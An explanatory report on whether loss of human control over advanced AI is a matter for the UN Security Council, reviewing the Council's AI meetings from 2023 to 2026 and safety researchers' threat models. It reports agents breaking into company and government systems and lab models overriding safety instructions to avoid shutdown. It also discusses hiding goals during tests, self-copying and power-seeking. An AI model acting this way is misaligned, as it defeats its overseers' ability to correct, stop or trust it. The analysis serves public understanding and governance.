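# Loss of human control over advanced AI as a threat to international peace and security

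## The Security Council's powers and the terms of the debate

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of human control over advanced AI as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The UN General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 experts in their personal capacity, under a resolution of August 2025. The Panel's findings do not go through UN review, and its mandate covers only non-military AI.

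The UN Security Council, the organ responsible for international peace, has held meetings on AI since 2023. It held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, on 23 September 2026, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Governments, scientists and company heads disagree about whether the Council should take up the subject. They disagree partly about what the Council can do, and partly because they use a few key words in different senses.

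### Who sits on the Council, and who sets its agenda

The Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, member states give the Council "primary responsibility for the maintenance of international peace and security" and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to carry out its decisions. The General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, can mostly only make recommendations.

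Each Council member has one vote. Procedural decisions require any nine votes. All other decisions require nine votes including those of the permanent members, so any permanent member can veto a resolution by voting against it. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have a veto, so the Council cannot adopt a binding measure on AI that either opposes.

Getting the Council to discuss a subject is much easier. Under the UN Security Council's provisional rules of procedure, members each hold the presidency for a month, in the English alphabetical order of their names. According to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a reference site on the Council's practice, most subjects now reach the agenda through informal agreement on a calendar of work at the start of each presidency. A president can therefore usually get a meeting on a subject it favours. Members adopt the agenda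 at the start of every formal meeting, and a state that opposes the discussion can object then. But the vote is procedural, so even a permanent member cannot stop the meeting alone.

Discussion of AI in the Council has depended heavily on this route. The Council has no standing agenda item on new technologies and no regular reporting on them, so its attention to them has depended on the interests of whichever member held the presidency, according to *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that monitors the Council. The United Kingdom, the United States and the Republic of Korea each used a presidency to call a formal meeting on AI before France did so in September 2026.

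### From a meeting to a binding measure

A Council meeting can end without a formal outcome, after invited experts have briefed the members and the members have read out their positions. Members also meet informally, chiefly in Arria-formula meetings, which individual members host to hear outside speakers. Security Council Report counted 23 Council meetings specifically on technology from late 2016 onwards and found that nearly two thirds had used the Arria format, partly because the subject is politically sensitive.

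Council members can speak jointly through a press statement or, with more weight, a presidential statement, which the president makes on behalf of the whole Council. The provisional rules mention neither. Both have existed in some form since 1946 but became common only in the early 1990s, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2012). Every Council document except a resolution requires consensus, according to a guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2023). One elected member can therefore hold up a non-binding statement, even though a resolution can pass over the objections of six members if none of them is permanent.

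Negotiations can still be difficult. According to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the Council was due to adopt its first presidential statement on terrorism in five years in September 2026, after reportedly tense negotiations in which new language on technology was one of the difficulties. A presidential statement of 21 October 2024 shows roughly how far members agreed on technology at that point. All fifteen, including the permanent five, accepted that scientific developments deserve more systematic attention from the Council when they affect international peace. Switzerland and other members had pressed for this. According to Security Council Report, attempts to secure practical follow-up, such as analytical reports from the Secretary-General, failed.

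A resolution is the Council's most formal product, but many resolutions only make recommendations. The Charter allows the Council to investigate situations that might lead to international friction and to propose ways of settling disputes. If it finds a "threat to the peace" under Article 39, in Chapter VII, it can impose compulsory measures. Article 41 allows it to require states to cut economic relations or communications with a target, and Article 42 allows it to authorise armed force. A call for "the Security Council to act on AI" could therefore mean anything from holding a debate to issuing an order that every government must obey, and people who make or resist such calls do not always specify which.

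### What the words mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest systems from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. These models are improving quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council in September 2026 that four years earlier an AI model could barely write one line of code, and that Anthropic's model now writes most of the company's code, according to *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, a report in the pan-Arab daily Asharq Al-Awsat.

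Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a more contested term. It commonly means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. One such system could do the work of an accountant, a programmer and a translator about as well as trained professionals. Other definitions require more or less than this, so two experts can agree on what existing systems can do and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as a system that outperformed the best specialists in every science and in military planning. In March 2026, Security Council Report still described AGI as hypothetical and mentioned superintelligence only in passing.

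American officials now use "superintelligence" differently. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that US government documents should use "superintelligence" instead. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", as MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reported. Kratsios was referring to the frontier AI that companies sell now, rather than to a future machine, the word's older meaning.

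An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, with little human direction at each step. A chatbot asked to arrange a holiday writes an itinerary, whereas an agent searches for flights, fills in the forms and pays. Agents vary in how independently they act, and *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes developing those that can write and run their own code beyond the constraints their makers set. It argues that full autonomy of this kind could let an agent override human control, and that semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

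Value alignment is the work of making an AI system act on intended goals or values. A bank might train an assistant to recommend the loan that suits the customer, even where another loan would earn the bank more. The bank, the customer and the regulator may want different things, which raises the question of whose intentions count. A system is misaligned when it pursues a goal that conflicts with what its developers or users intended. The bank's assistant would be misaligned if it had learned in training that flattering customers led to good ratings, and so steered them to whatever loan they seemed to hope for.

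Loss of control, finally, concerns what people can still do about a system. Suppose that a company orders an agent to halt, but the agent has already started copies of itself on rented servers that nobody at the company can trace. The order stops one copy while the others keep running. The Panel's definition also covers less extreme cases because it includes the word "reliably". Operators who can usually stop a system but cannot count on doing so have already lost control of it in this sense, perhaps before any harm occurs. Milder signs have appeared in tests. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the Panel's July 2026 report noted that AI systems in controlled laboratory settings had overridden their safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk, according to the House of Lords Library, which prepares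 briefings for the upper house of the British parliament.

Diplomats often use "human control" in a different sense, to mean the requirement that people, not machines, decide on attacks and the use of nuclear weapons. An army could fully meet that requirement while a civilian company lost control of an AI agent that had nothing to do with weapons.

### Malfunction, misuse and misalignment

People easily confuse misalignment with a breakdown or a crime. Suppose an electricity company wants as few power cuts as possible and puts an AI agent in charge of its network. The developers trained the agent by rewarding it for keeping the number of recorded cuts low. One winter night, a whole district loses power.

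The blackout may have been a malfunction, caused by a faulty software update that made the agent misread a sensor and open the wrong switch. In that case the system failed at its task, and engineers can look for the fault and repair it. Or it may have been misuse, if a criminal gained access to the agent and ordered the blackout to demand a ransom. The system would then have done what it was told by someone who intended the harm.

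Now suppose that nothing broke and nobody gave such an order. Weeks earlier, the agent had disconnected the district's meters, because unrecorded power cuts do not count against it, and had altered its logs so that the engineers would not reverse the change. With the meters disconnected, the repair crews got no warning that a line was failing. This is misalignment, because the agent was competently pursuing a low number of recorded cuts, while the company wanted it to keep the power on.

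The difference affects how to respond. Better engineering makes malfunctions rarer, and policing and limits on access can reduce misuse. But greater capability makes a misaligned system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal, and at hiding it if concealment helps. Misalignment alone is not loss of control. If the company's engineers notice the missing meters and switch the agent off, they have kept control of a misaligned system. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, holds that people could lose control when three things coincide: the system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to.

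Real events are also harder to interpret than a hypothetical blackout. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew the immediate lesson that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Both can be true of the same incident, and governments will propose quite different remedies depending on which they stress.

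### The question for the Council

It is unclear whether a danger that arises inside private companies, with no hostile state behind it, is a matter for the Security Council. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, the Council was designed for identifiable actors, attributable conduct, and threats that its members would recognise as such. In a pure case of loss of control, no government attacks anyone, and the company that built the system did not want the outcome either. Companies are not UN members, and the Council's decisions bind states, so it would ordinarily have to reach a developer through the government of the country where the developer works. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that country is the United States, which has a veto. The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except for enforcement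 measures under Chapter VII.

None of this rules out Council action. Security Council Report points out that the Charter's rules on peace and security concern effects, whatever technology produces them. The Council has already treated an epidemic as a threat to peace, and its members decide what counts as a threat largely by political judgement.

France's reasoning in September 2026 shows how easily arguments about loss of control and misuse can be mixed. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that France had called the meeting because of incidents that summer in which certain models escaped control and entered companies' information systems, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026). But according to the Center on International Cooperation, France justifies the Council's involvement on the ground that AI gives more people access to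 cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which is an argument about misuse. A state could accept that argument entirely and still deny that the Council should deal with loss of control when there is no attacker.

Four positions run through the debate:

- Loss of control is itself a threat to international peace. Amodei took this view when he told the Council that such risks were serious enough to concern it, and not only ministries of economy or technology.
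- The danger lies in how people use AI, above all in war. UN Secretary-General António Guterres put the weight there in 2025, when he warned the Council against letting "killer robots" take control of warfare, as UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported.
- Authority over AI belongs to individual nations, which should write their own rules and answer to their own citizens. This is the position of the United States.
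- The world needs shared rules and fair access to the technology, so that a few countries and companies do not keep its benefits and its defences to themselves. China, which is not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), stands closest to this position among the permanent members.

A speaker can hold more than one of these views. Amodei named both loss of control and terrorists with biological weapons as dangers. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that unequal access to powerful AI was the greater danger, even though AI agents had attacked his own company two months earlier.

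## The Council's meetings on AI, 2023 to 2026

The Security Council held four formal meetings on AI between July 2023 and early October 2026. Their official titles are too broad to show what they were about. At least the last three came under the agenda item "Maintenance of international peace and security", which Council presidents use for all kinds of themes. The convenor's stated purpose and choice of briefers, the invited speakers who open a meeting, are better guides.

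| Meeting and convenor | Stated purpose | Briefers | Place of loss of control | Formal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023, 9381st meeting. United Kingdom; Foreign Secretary James Cleverly in the chair | To consider how AI will affect the Council's work, and to start shaping global governance | António Guterres; Jack Clark (Anthropic); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) | A few remarks by Zeng and Clark; members spoke mostly about weapons, disinformation and development | None known |
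| 19 December 2024, 9821st meeting. United States; Secretary of State Antony Blinken in the chair | To discuss AI and the maintenance of international peace and security; the title has no narrower theme | Guterres; Yann LeCun (Meta); Fei-Fei Li (Stanford) | Absent from the title | None known |
| 24 September 2025, 10005th meeting, an open debate with later sittings. Republic of Korea; President Lee Jae Myung in the chair | To discuss AI's benefits and risks, its responsible use (including by armed forces) and the Council's possible role | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; Yejin Choi (Stanford) | The last of three risks that Bengio named; absent from the stated aims | None known |
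| 23 September 2026, a ministerial briefing. France; Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot in the chair | To discuss how to respond to the risks that fast-moving AI poses to international peace and security | Bengio; Sam Altman (OpenAI); Dario Amodei (Anthropic); Clément Delangue (Hugging Face) | A main theme, beside misuse and concentrated power | No agreement |

None of the four meetings appears to have produced a resolution or a presidential statement. The closest thing to a formal text on the subject is the October 2024 presidential statement on scientific developments, which was issued two months before the American meeting and did not result from any of the four.

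### 2023: a new subject for the Council

Britain called the first meeting less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the United Nations' press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, Cleverly told members they were meeting because AI would affect the Council's own work. He mentioned strategic stability, deterrence, disinformation and the help that AI could give to anyone seeking weapons of mass destruction. He added that governments urgently needed to shape global rules because "AI knows no borders", as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported. Britain planned to address the safety of advanced AI separately, and Cleverly said it would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn.

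Guterres spoke mostly about harms that people could already see or easily imagine, such as hate speech, authoritarian surveillance and cyberattacks on peacekeeping operations. He also worried about malfunctioning AI systems and AI's interaction with nuclear weapons. Neither concern amounted to a warning about systems that competently pursue the wrong goal.

The other two briefers came closer to discussing loss of control. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, traced the threat to AI's potential for misuse and its unpredictability. He considered AI unpredictable partly because users find applications the developers never thought of, and partly because a system might itself behave chaotically after its release. Zeng thought that existing systems had no real understanding and should not be called intelligent, yet he told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and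 the long term. He said that, in the long term, people had not given superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humans". This described loss of control in its strongest form, but it took up a sentence or two of a briefing that also covered disinformation, diplomacy and nuclear command.

Members mostly discussed subjects other than loss of control. Brazil called for meaningful human control over weapons. Ecuador's representative described the challenge that robotic warfare poses to disarmament as "existential". Ghana described how the UN mission in Libya had used AI to learn what Libyans thought of particular policies. Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all.

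Zeng proposed that the Council create a working group on AI for peace and security. Three years later, it had no such body. The Center on International Cooperation believes the permanent members lack the consensus that a dedicated body would need. Other parts of the UN followed up instead. Guterres set up a 39-member advisory body later in 2023, and the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel in 2025.

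### Informal meetings

Council members also discussed AI outside the formal sessions, and their choice of subjects is evidence of what they thought mattered. In December 2023 Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted an Arria-formula meeting on AI's effect on hate speech, disinformation and misinformation, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 4 April 2025 Greece, France and the Republic of Korea hosted another, on using safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI to maintain peace.

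On 2 September 2026, three weeks before the French meeting, the Council held an informal interactive dialogue, a private discussion off the formal record. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it focused on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. The dialogue was therefore about AI as a tool for the UN's work rather than as a danger. The Center thinks permanent members will find it easier to agree on these uses than on limits to the military AI they are developing themselves.

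### 2024 and 2025: scientists at the table

The meeting convened by the United States in December 2024 had the broadest title of the four, listed on the agenda as "Artificial intelligence". Guterres thanked Washington for convening a session on AI and the maintenance of international peace and security, according to a machine-made transcript from the United Nations. Both outside briefers were scientists. LeCun was then Meta's chief AI scientist and already a well-known sceptic of warnings that AI will escape human control. Li co-directed Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and sat on the Secretary-General's scientific advisory board.

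The proposals at that meeting seem to have been about institutions. According to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), Guterres asked states to set up an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, and Li suggested a multilateral research institute. Much of that account was generated by software, so it is weak evidence of what anyone said. But the General Assembly did create the panel and the dialogue the following August.

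The Republic of Korea made a meeting on AI the signature event of its Council presidency in September 2025. At the start of the month it was planning a briefing. By the eve of the meeting, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), this had become an open debate, in which states outside the Council can ask to speak. The meeting began on 24 September and needed two more sittings. The speakers' list for the first of those two sittings alone included 39 states and the Holy See.

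The Korean government set out its plans in a concept note, the background paper that a presidency circulates before a themed meeting. The government sent it to the Secretary-General with a letter dated 18 September, and its document number is S/2025/593. The United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) lists three aims for the debate. States were to reflect on how to get the most benefit from AI at the least risk to peace, compare their approaches to responsible development and use (including by armed forces), and consider what role the Council might have. None of the aims mentions loss of control, though "risk" is broad enough to include it.

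Bengio, speaking by video, raised the loss of human control over advanced AI. He picked out three dangers from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by more than 100 experts that he chairs. These were the concentration of power, malicious use and "the risk of misalignment", which at its extreme includes loss of control, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), another automatic transcript. He used "misalignment" loosely, since his examples of the trouble it already causes included deepfakes, which usually involve people misusing a tool that does what they ask.

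Guterres had spoken just before him and had also made human control his first priority, but he meant control over the use of force. His other priorities were coherent global regulation, the integrity of information in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI capacity. Choi, the third briefer, concentrated on who gets to build and use AI, and discussed neither kind of control.

### 2026: company heads and recent incidents

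France changed the lineup of briefers. Three of the four ran AI companies, and Guterres, who had briefed all three earlier meetings, did not brief this one. Bengio spoke first, then Altman, and The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Amodei and Delangue would follow by video link.

Three of the four also named loss of control as a major risk. Bengio listed it with catastrophic misuse and the concentration of power, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Altman described two ways things could go badly wrong, the first being to lose control of AI's future altogether. Amodei named it alongside misuse. Delangue, the exception, warned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

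A Chinese scientist raised the risk of losing control of AI in passing in 2023, and Bengio put it third on a list in 2025. By 2026, most of the invited speakers, two of whom led companies that build such systems, agreed that it was a risk.

Recent incidents explain much of this. Earlier briefers had to ask the Council to imagine a system outside human control. By September 2026, members could consider the July attack on Hugging Face, and the Scientific Panel had published its analysis of the attack only days before. While the Council was meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and opened non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The site held statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. A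 foreign company's software entering a government's system is much easier to present as a matter between states than a forecast about superintelligence is.

But governments were also talking about AI far more. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate that month mentioned it, compared with five statements four years earlier. With that much interest, some Council president would probably have called a meeting on AI in 2026 even without any incident. The incidents better explain why France chose this theme than why the Council met.

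The session ended with speeches and, according to RMF24's Polish radio report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*, produced neither an international agreement nor a common limit on the pace of AI development.

### How many members named the risk

The number of members who raised loss of human control over AI is a better measure of the Council's own concern than briefers' remarks, because briefers speak only for themselves and the president largely chooses them. Members' statements can be searched for "loss of control" (or variants such as "losing control"), "misalignment" and "superintelligence". Calls for human control over weapons do not count, because they concern a different problem.

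The 2025 debate allows the fullest count because the United Nations press summary of its first sitting, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, includes remarks from all fifteen members. None of them uses any of the three terms in the summary, and Bengio is the only speaker who does.

The UN summary reports that David Lammy, speaking for Britain, warned of "super-powerful AI", but it omits his sentence "superintelligence is on the horizon", which appears in the British government's version, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*. Including that sentence raises the count to one in fifteen, but the case is doubtful. Lammy went on to describe a technology able to act on people's behalf, with astounding promise as well as power, and he was announcing superintelligence more than warning that people might lose control of it.

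Two other members touched on the subject in 2025 without using the terms. President Lee compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow up to devour its owners, and said that AI might soon judge and decide for itself. The American delegate said that ideological fixations endanger progress, and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among them.

The UN's 2023 press summary reports the statements of Britain, Japan, Mozambique, the United Arab Emirates, China, the United States and Brazil at some length, and none of the three terms appears in them. China came closest when it said it hoped AI would not become a "runaway horse", a phrase that appears in the news agency report but not in the UN summary. Mozambique spoke of possible catastrophic outcomes but did not link them to a system that nobody can stop.

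The figure for December 2024 has to come from the United Nations' 23-page verbatim record of that month's meeting, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), and not from the short accounts of it.

Press coverage of the 2026 meeting concentrates on the five permanent members. Judged by meaning rather than vocabulary, two of them raised the risk of losing control of AI, France plainly and Russia in general terms. A word search would be badly misleading. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, would score highest on "superintelligence", which he used repeatedly in his government's new sense of the word, but he argued against alarm. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Russia's deputy representative used none of the terms, yet he said that reducing the risks of AI begins with ensuring human control over how it functions. He wanted each state to decide on those controls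 for itself. Barrot, speaking for France, told the Council that people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks must keep pace with AI's capabilities. He also compared the state of AI to the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on its crew.

The results are none of seven members in 2023, at most one of fifteen in 2025 and two of five in 2026. These counts are minimums, and they cannot be read as a trend because the groups differ and most of the figures rest on summaries and news reports. The UN's automatic transcripts would not be enough to settle the counts, because they contain errors. The 2024 transcript gives LeCun's name as "Jan Laakmann" and the 2025 one gives Bengio's as "Joshua Vencio", so the software could easily garble technical terms too. Searching for "control" alone would also return many irrelevant passages. In 2025, for example, Yemen's vice-president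 was talking about terrorists when he feared an escalation "that we might not be able to control".

### Whether the 2026 meeting was the first of its kind

The Center on International Cooperation calls the French meeting the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and El Balad, an Egyptian news site, said much the same on the day. The record supports this. The British meeting in 2023 and the Korean meeting in 2025 were about the opportunities and risks of AI in general, and the title of the American meeting was no narrower. The strongest other candidate is the Arria-formula meeting of April 2025, which had the word "safe" in its theme, but it was informal and was about using AI for peace.

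The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, mentions only the risk of losing control. That fairly describes what was new, but the meeting was broader. Its theme was "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". Amodei spoke about biological weapons as well, Altman about concentrated power and Delangue about inequality, and France's case for involving the Council rested largely on misuse.

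The best evidence for the stronger claim comes from a European diplomat who spoke anonymously before the meeting. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, the diplomat said the meeting's chief purpose was to draw attention to ways in which AI could slip out of control and endanger states. The diplomat said the central issue was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war. That worry is real, but it differs from the one raised by the summer's incidents, since the attack on Hugging Face involved no armed forces.

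## How safety researchers think control could be lost

Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 against giving machines purposes that differ from what people want (Kasirzadeh, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, 2024). Safety researchers have since developed this warning into a threat model, a step-by-step account of how harm could occur. In the best-known version, ordinary training produces a capable system with the wrong goal, and people find out too late to correct it. Other researchers think people could lose control gradually, without any AI system turning against them.

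### How a system ends up with the wrong goal

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure, rather than writing goals into them by hand. The measure is only a proxy for what the developers want, and researchers use the term "reward misspecification" when the proxy does not match that intention. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad describes an experiment that rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head, which kept it from seeing any dry tomatoes, and stopped watering.

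Human judgement can be a faulty proxy too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which developers trained AI systems on people's ratings of the systems' answers. The systems got better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. Getting the coin and going to that place therefore earned the same reward, so the researchers could not tell from the training scores which goal the agent had learned. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Testers catch this kind of error only if they think to try a situation in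 which the two goals lead to different behaviour.

Safety researchers use "goal" to mean a system's stable tendency to bring about some result. The term does not imply that the system is conscious or wants anything in the way a person does.

### Why many different goals might lead to power

An agent that runs to the wrong corner of a video game is harmless, but the threat model depends on many kinds of wrong goals becoming dangerous in similar ways. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that they would, because money, computing power, access to other systems and continued operation help with almost any goal. A capable agent therefore has a reason to seek them whatever its final goal. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. In Bostrom's well-known illustration, a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips might kill people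 because they could switch it off, and use their bodies as raw material, without any malice towards them.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to put the idea on a mathematical footing. Their simplest example has an agent at a junction. It can go left into a small room, go right into a room with more options, or shut down for good. Each position in this little world pays the agent some reward at every step, but nobody knows in advance which positions pay well. Suppose that each reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down gets the same reward for ever, and on average that reward is 1/2. In the right-hand room it can settle in whichever of two positions pays more, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. The left-hand room comes out in between. Turner and colleagues call this average the agent's power:

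POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here, s is the agent's current position, and V* is the most reward it could collect from there onwards. The letter γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to later rewards. Subtracting R(s), the reward for the current position, leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. E means the average over all the reward functions the agent might have.

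The general result holds even when rewards are not uniformly random. For any reward function under which shutting down is best, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other lasting state produces one under which staying on is best. If an agent could settle in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, being switched off is best in only a tenth of the possible ways to assign the rewards to those states. Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. Most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, because a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

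Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They only conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at everyone else's expense. The theorems describe optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, whereas real systems learn imperfect behaviour in a world they observe only partly. Developers also try to choose good rewards rather than drawing them at random. Turner and colleagues caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

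Thorstad thinks the thesis conflates claims of very different strength. Power would help many agents reach their goals, but that does not mean they would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

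He also objects to the counting argument. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By Turner's theorem, most reward functions would then favour going to Dreamland, so designers could remove the danger by offering it. If a sophisticated agent would instead recognise that all these states are equivalent, then counting states was never a good guide to whether it would accept shutdown.

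This seriously weakens the theorem as a forecast. It weakens the informal argument less, because that argument does not rely on counting. An agent with a definite aim in the outside world will usually achieve less of it when switched off. How far such an agent would go is a separate question. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The idea may therefore be of little use for predicting how today's office assistants will behave, but of more use for the systems that worry people most.

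Thorstad's other main objection is that the classic examples involve simple programs, while language models understand what people mean. He told the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence instructed to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. This weakens the idea that an advanced system would take its instructions too literally. It is weaker evidence of how a system would act, since one that can explain why an action is wrong may still take it when training has rewarded similar actions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also built on language models.

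### Concealment, copies and speed

Suppose a system has the wrong goal and is capable enough to take account of its own situation. If its developers would retrain it on discovering the goal, revealing the goal makes the system less likely to achieve it. Behaving well during tests helps the system whether its goal is right or wrong, so the developers can no longer use good test results to determine which kind of goal it has.

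Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, takes this further in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Such a system might keep behaving well long after its release because an open bid for power would not yet be worth the risk of detection. Other disruptions could later make it worth the risk. But he does not think concealment is inevitable. The system's goal would have to extend beyond the task at hand, release would have to serve that goal, and the deception would have to escape people looking for it.

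Carlsmith compares a misaligned AI agent with contamination from a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but the agent might also actively try to spread and to evade the people trying to contain it. It could also copy itself, and he imagines a case with so many backups that destroying them all would require an extreme measure such as shutting down the internet. The copies might share information and coordinate better than human groups do.

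Speed could make AI systems harder to control in two ways. Computer hardware operates far faster than neurons, so a system might complete many steps before a person noticed the first. AI systems might also take over much of the work of improving AI, which would give developers less time to learn from one generation's failures before the next arrived.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith turned this chain into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He is concerned with systems that outperform the best people at tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or military strategy, and that also make and carry out plans and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

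| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Running product | Final result if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
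| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. In a May 2022 note, he raised it to more than 10% without giving new figures for the separate premises.

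Because the figures are multiplied together, changing one of them changes the total in the same proportion. If the chance that alignment is much harder doubles from 40% to 80%, the total doubles to about 10%, and if it falls to 10%, the total falls to 1.3%. A reader who takes the first two premises as settled, as many people in the industry now would, gets just under 10%. But the premises are linked. If powerful systems arrive decades before 2070, developers will have had less time to learn to make them safe, so the probability of the alignment premise should rise too. When Carlsmith put low and high values into all six premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

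The figure in the middle of the table may be the most relevant to the Security Council, because AI could threaten international peace without permanently disempowering humanity. Carlsmith's original numbers gave a 13.5% chance that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. People who reject his final steps as fanciful might still accept his argument up to this point.

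The main criticism of multiplying such estimates is that it tends to produce low numbers whatever the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose early writing did much to start the debate about superintelligence, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to call any step 99% likely, so adding steps makes the product smaller. Ten steps at 90% each come to 35%. Each estimate should also assume that the earlier steps have already happened, which people find hard to imagine. Someone who pictured a world in which misaligned AI had just done a trillion dollars of damage might feel much less sure that it would stop there. The conclusion could also be true even if a premise were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of curiosity rather than for profit.

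Carlsmith accepts the last point and treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound for catastrophes of this kind. To test the others, he reduced the argument to three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he partly concedes, this is a weak check because he was already used to his earlier numbers. He also notes that a shorter argument can hide steps that must all happen. How finely to divide the argument is partly the author's choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar ground but lists as a separate precondition that some systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

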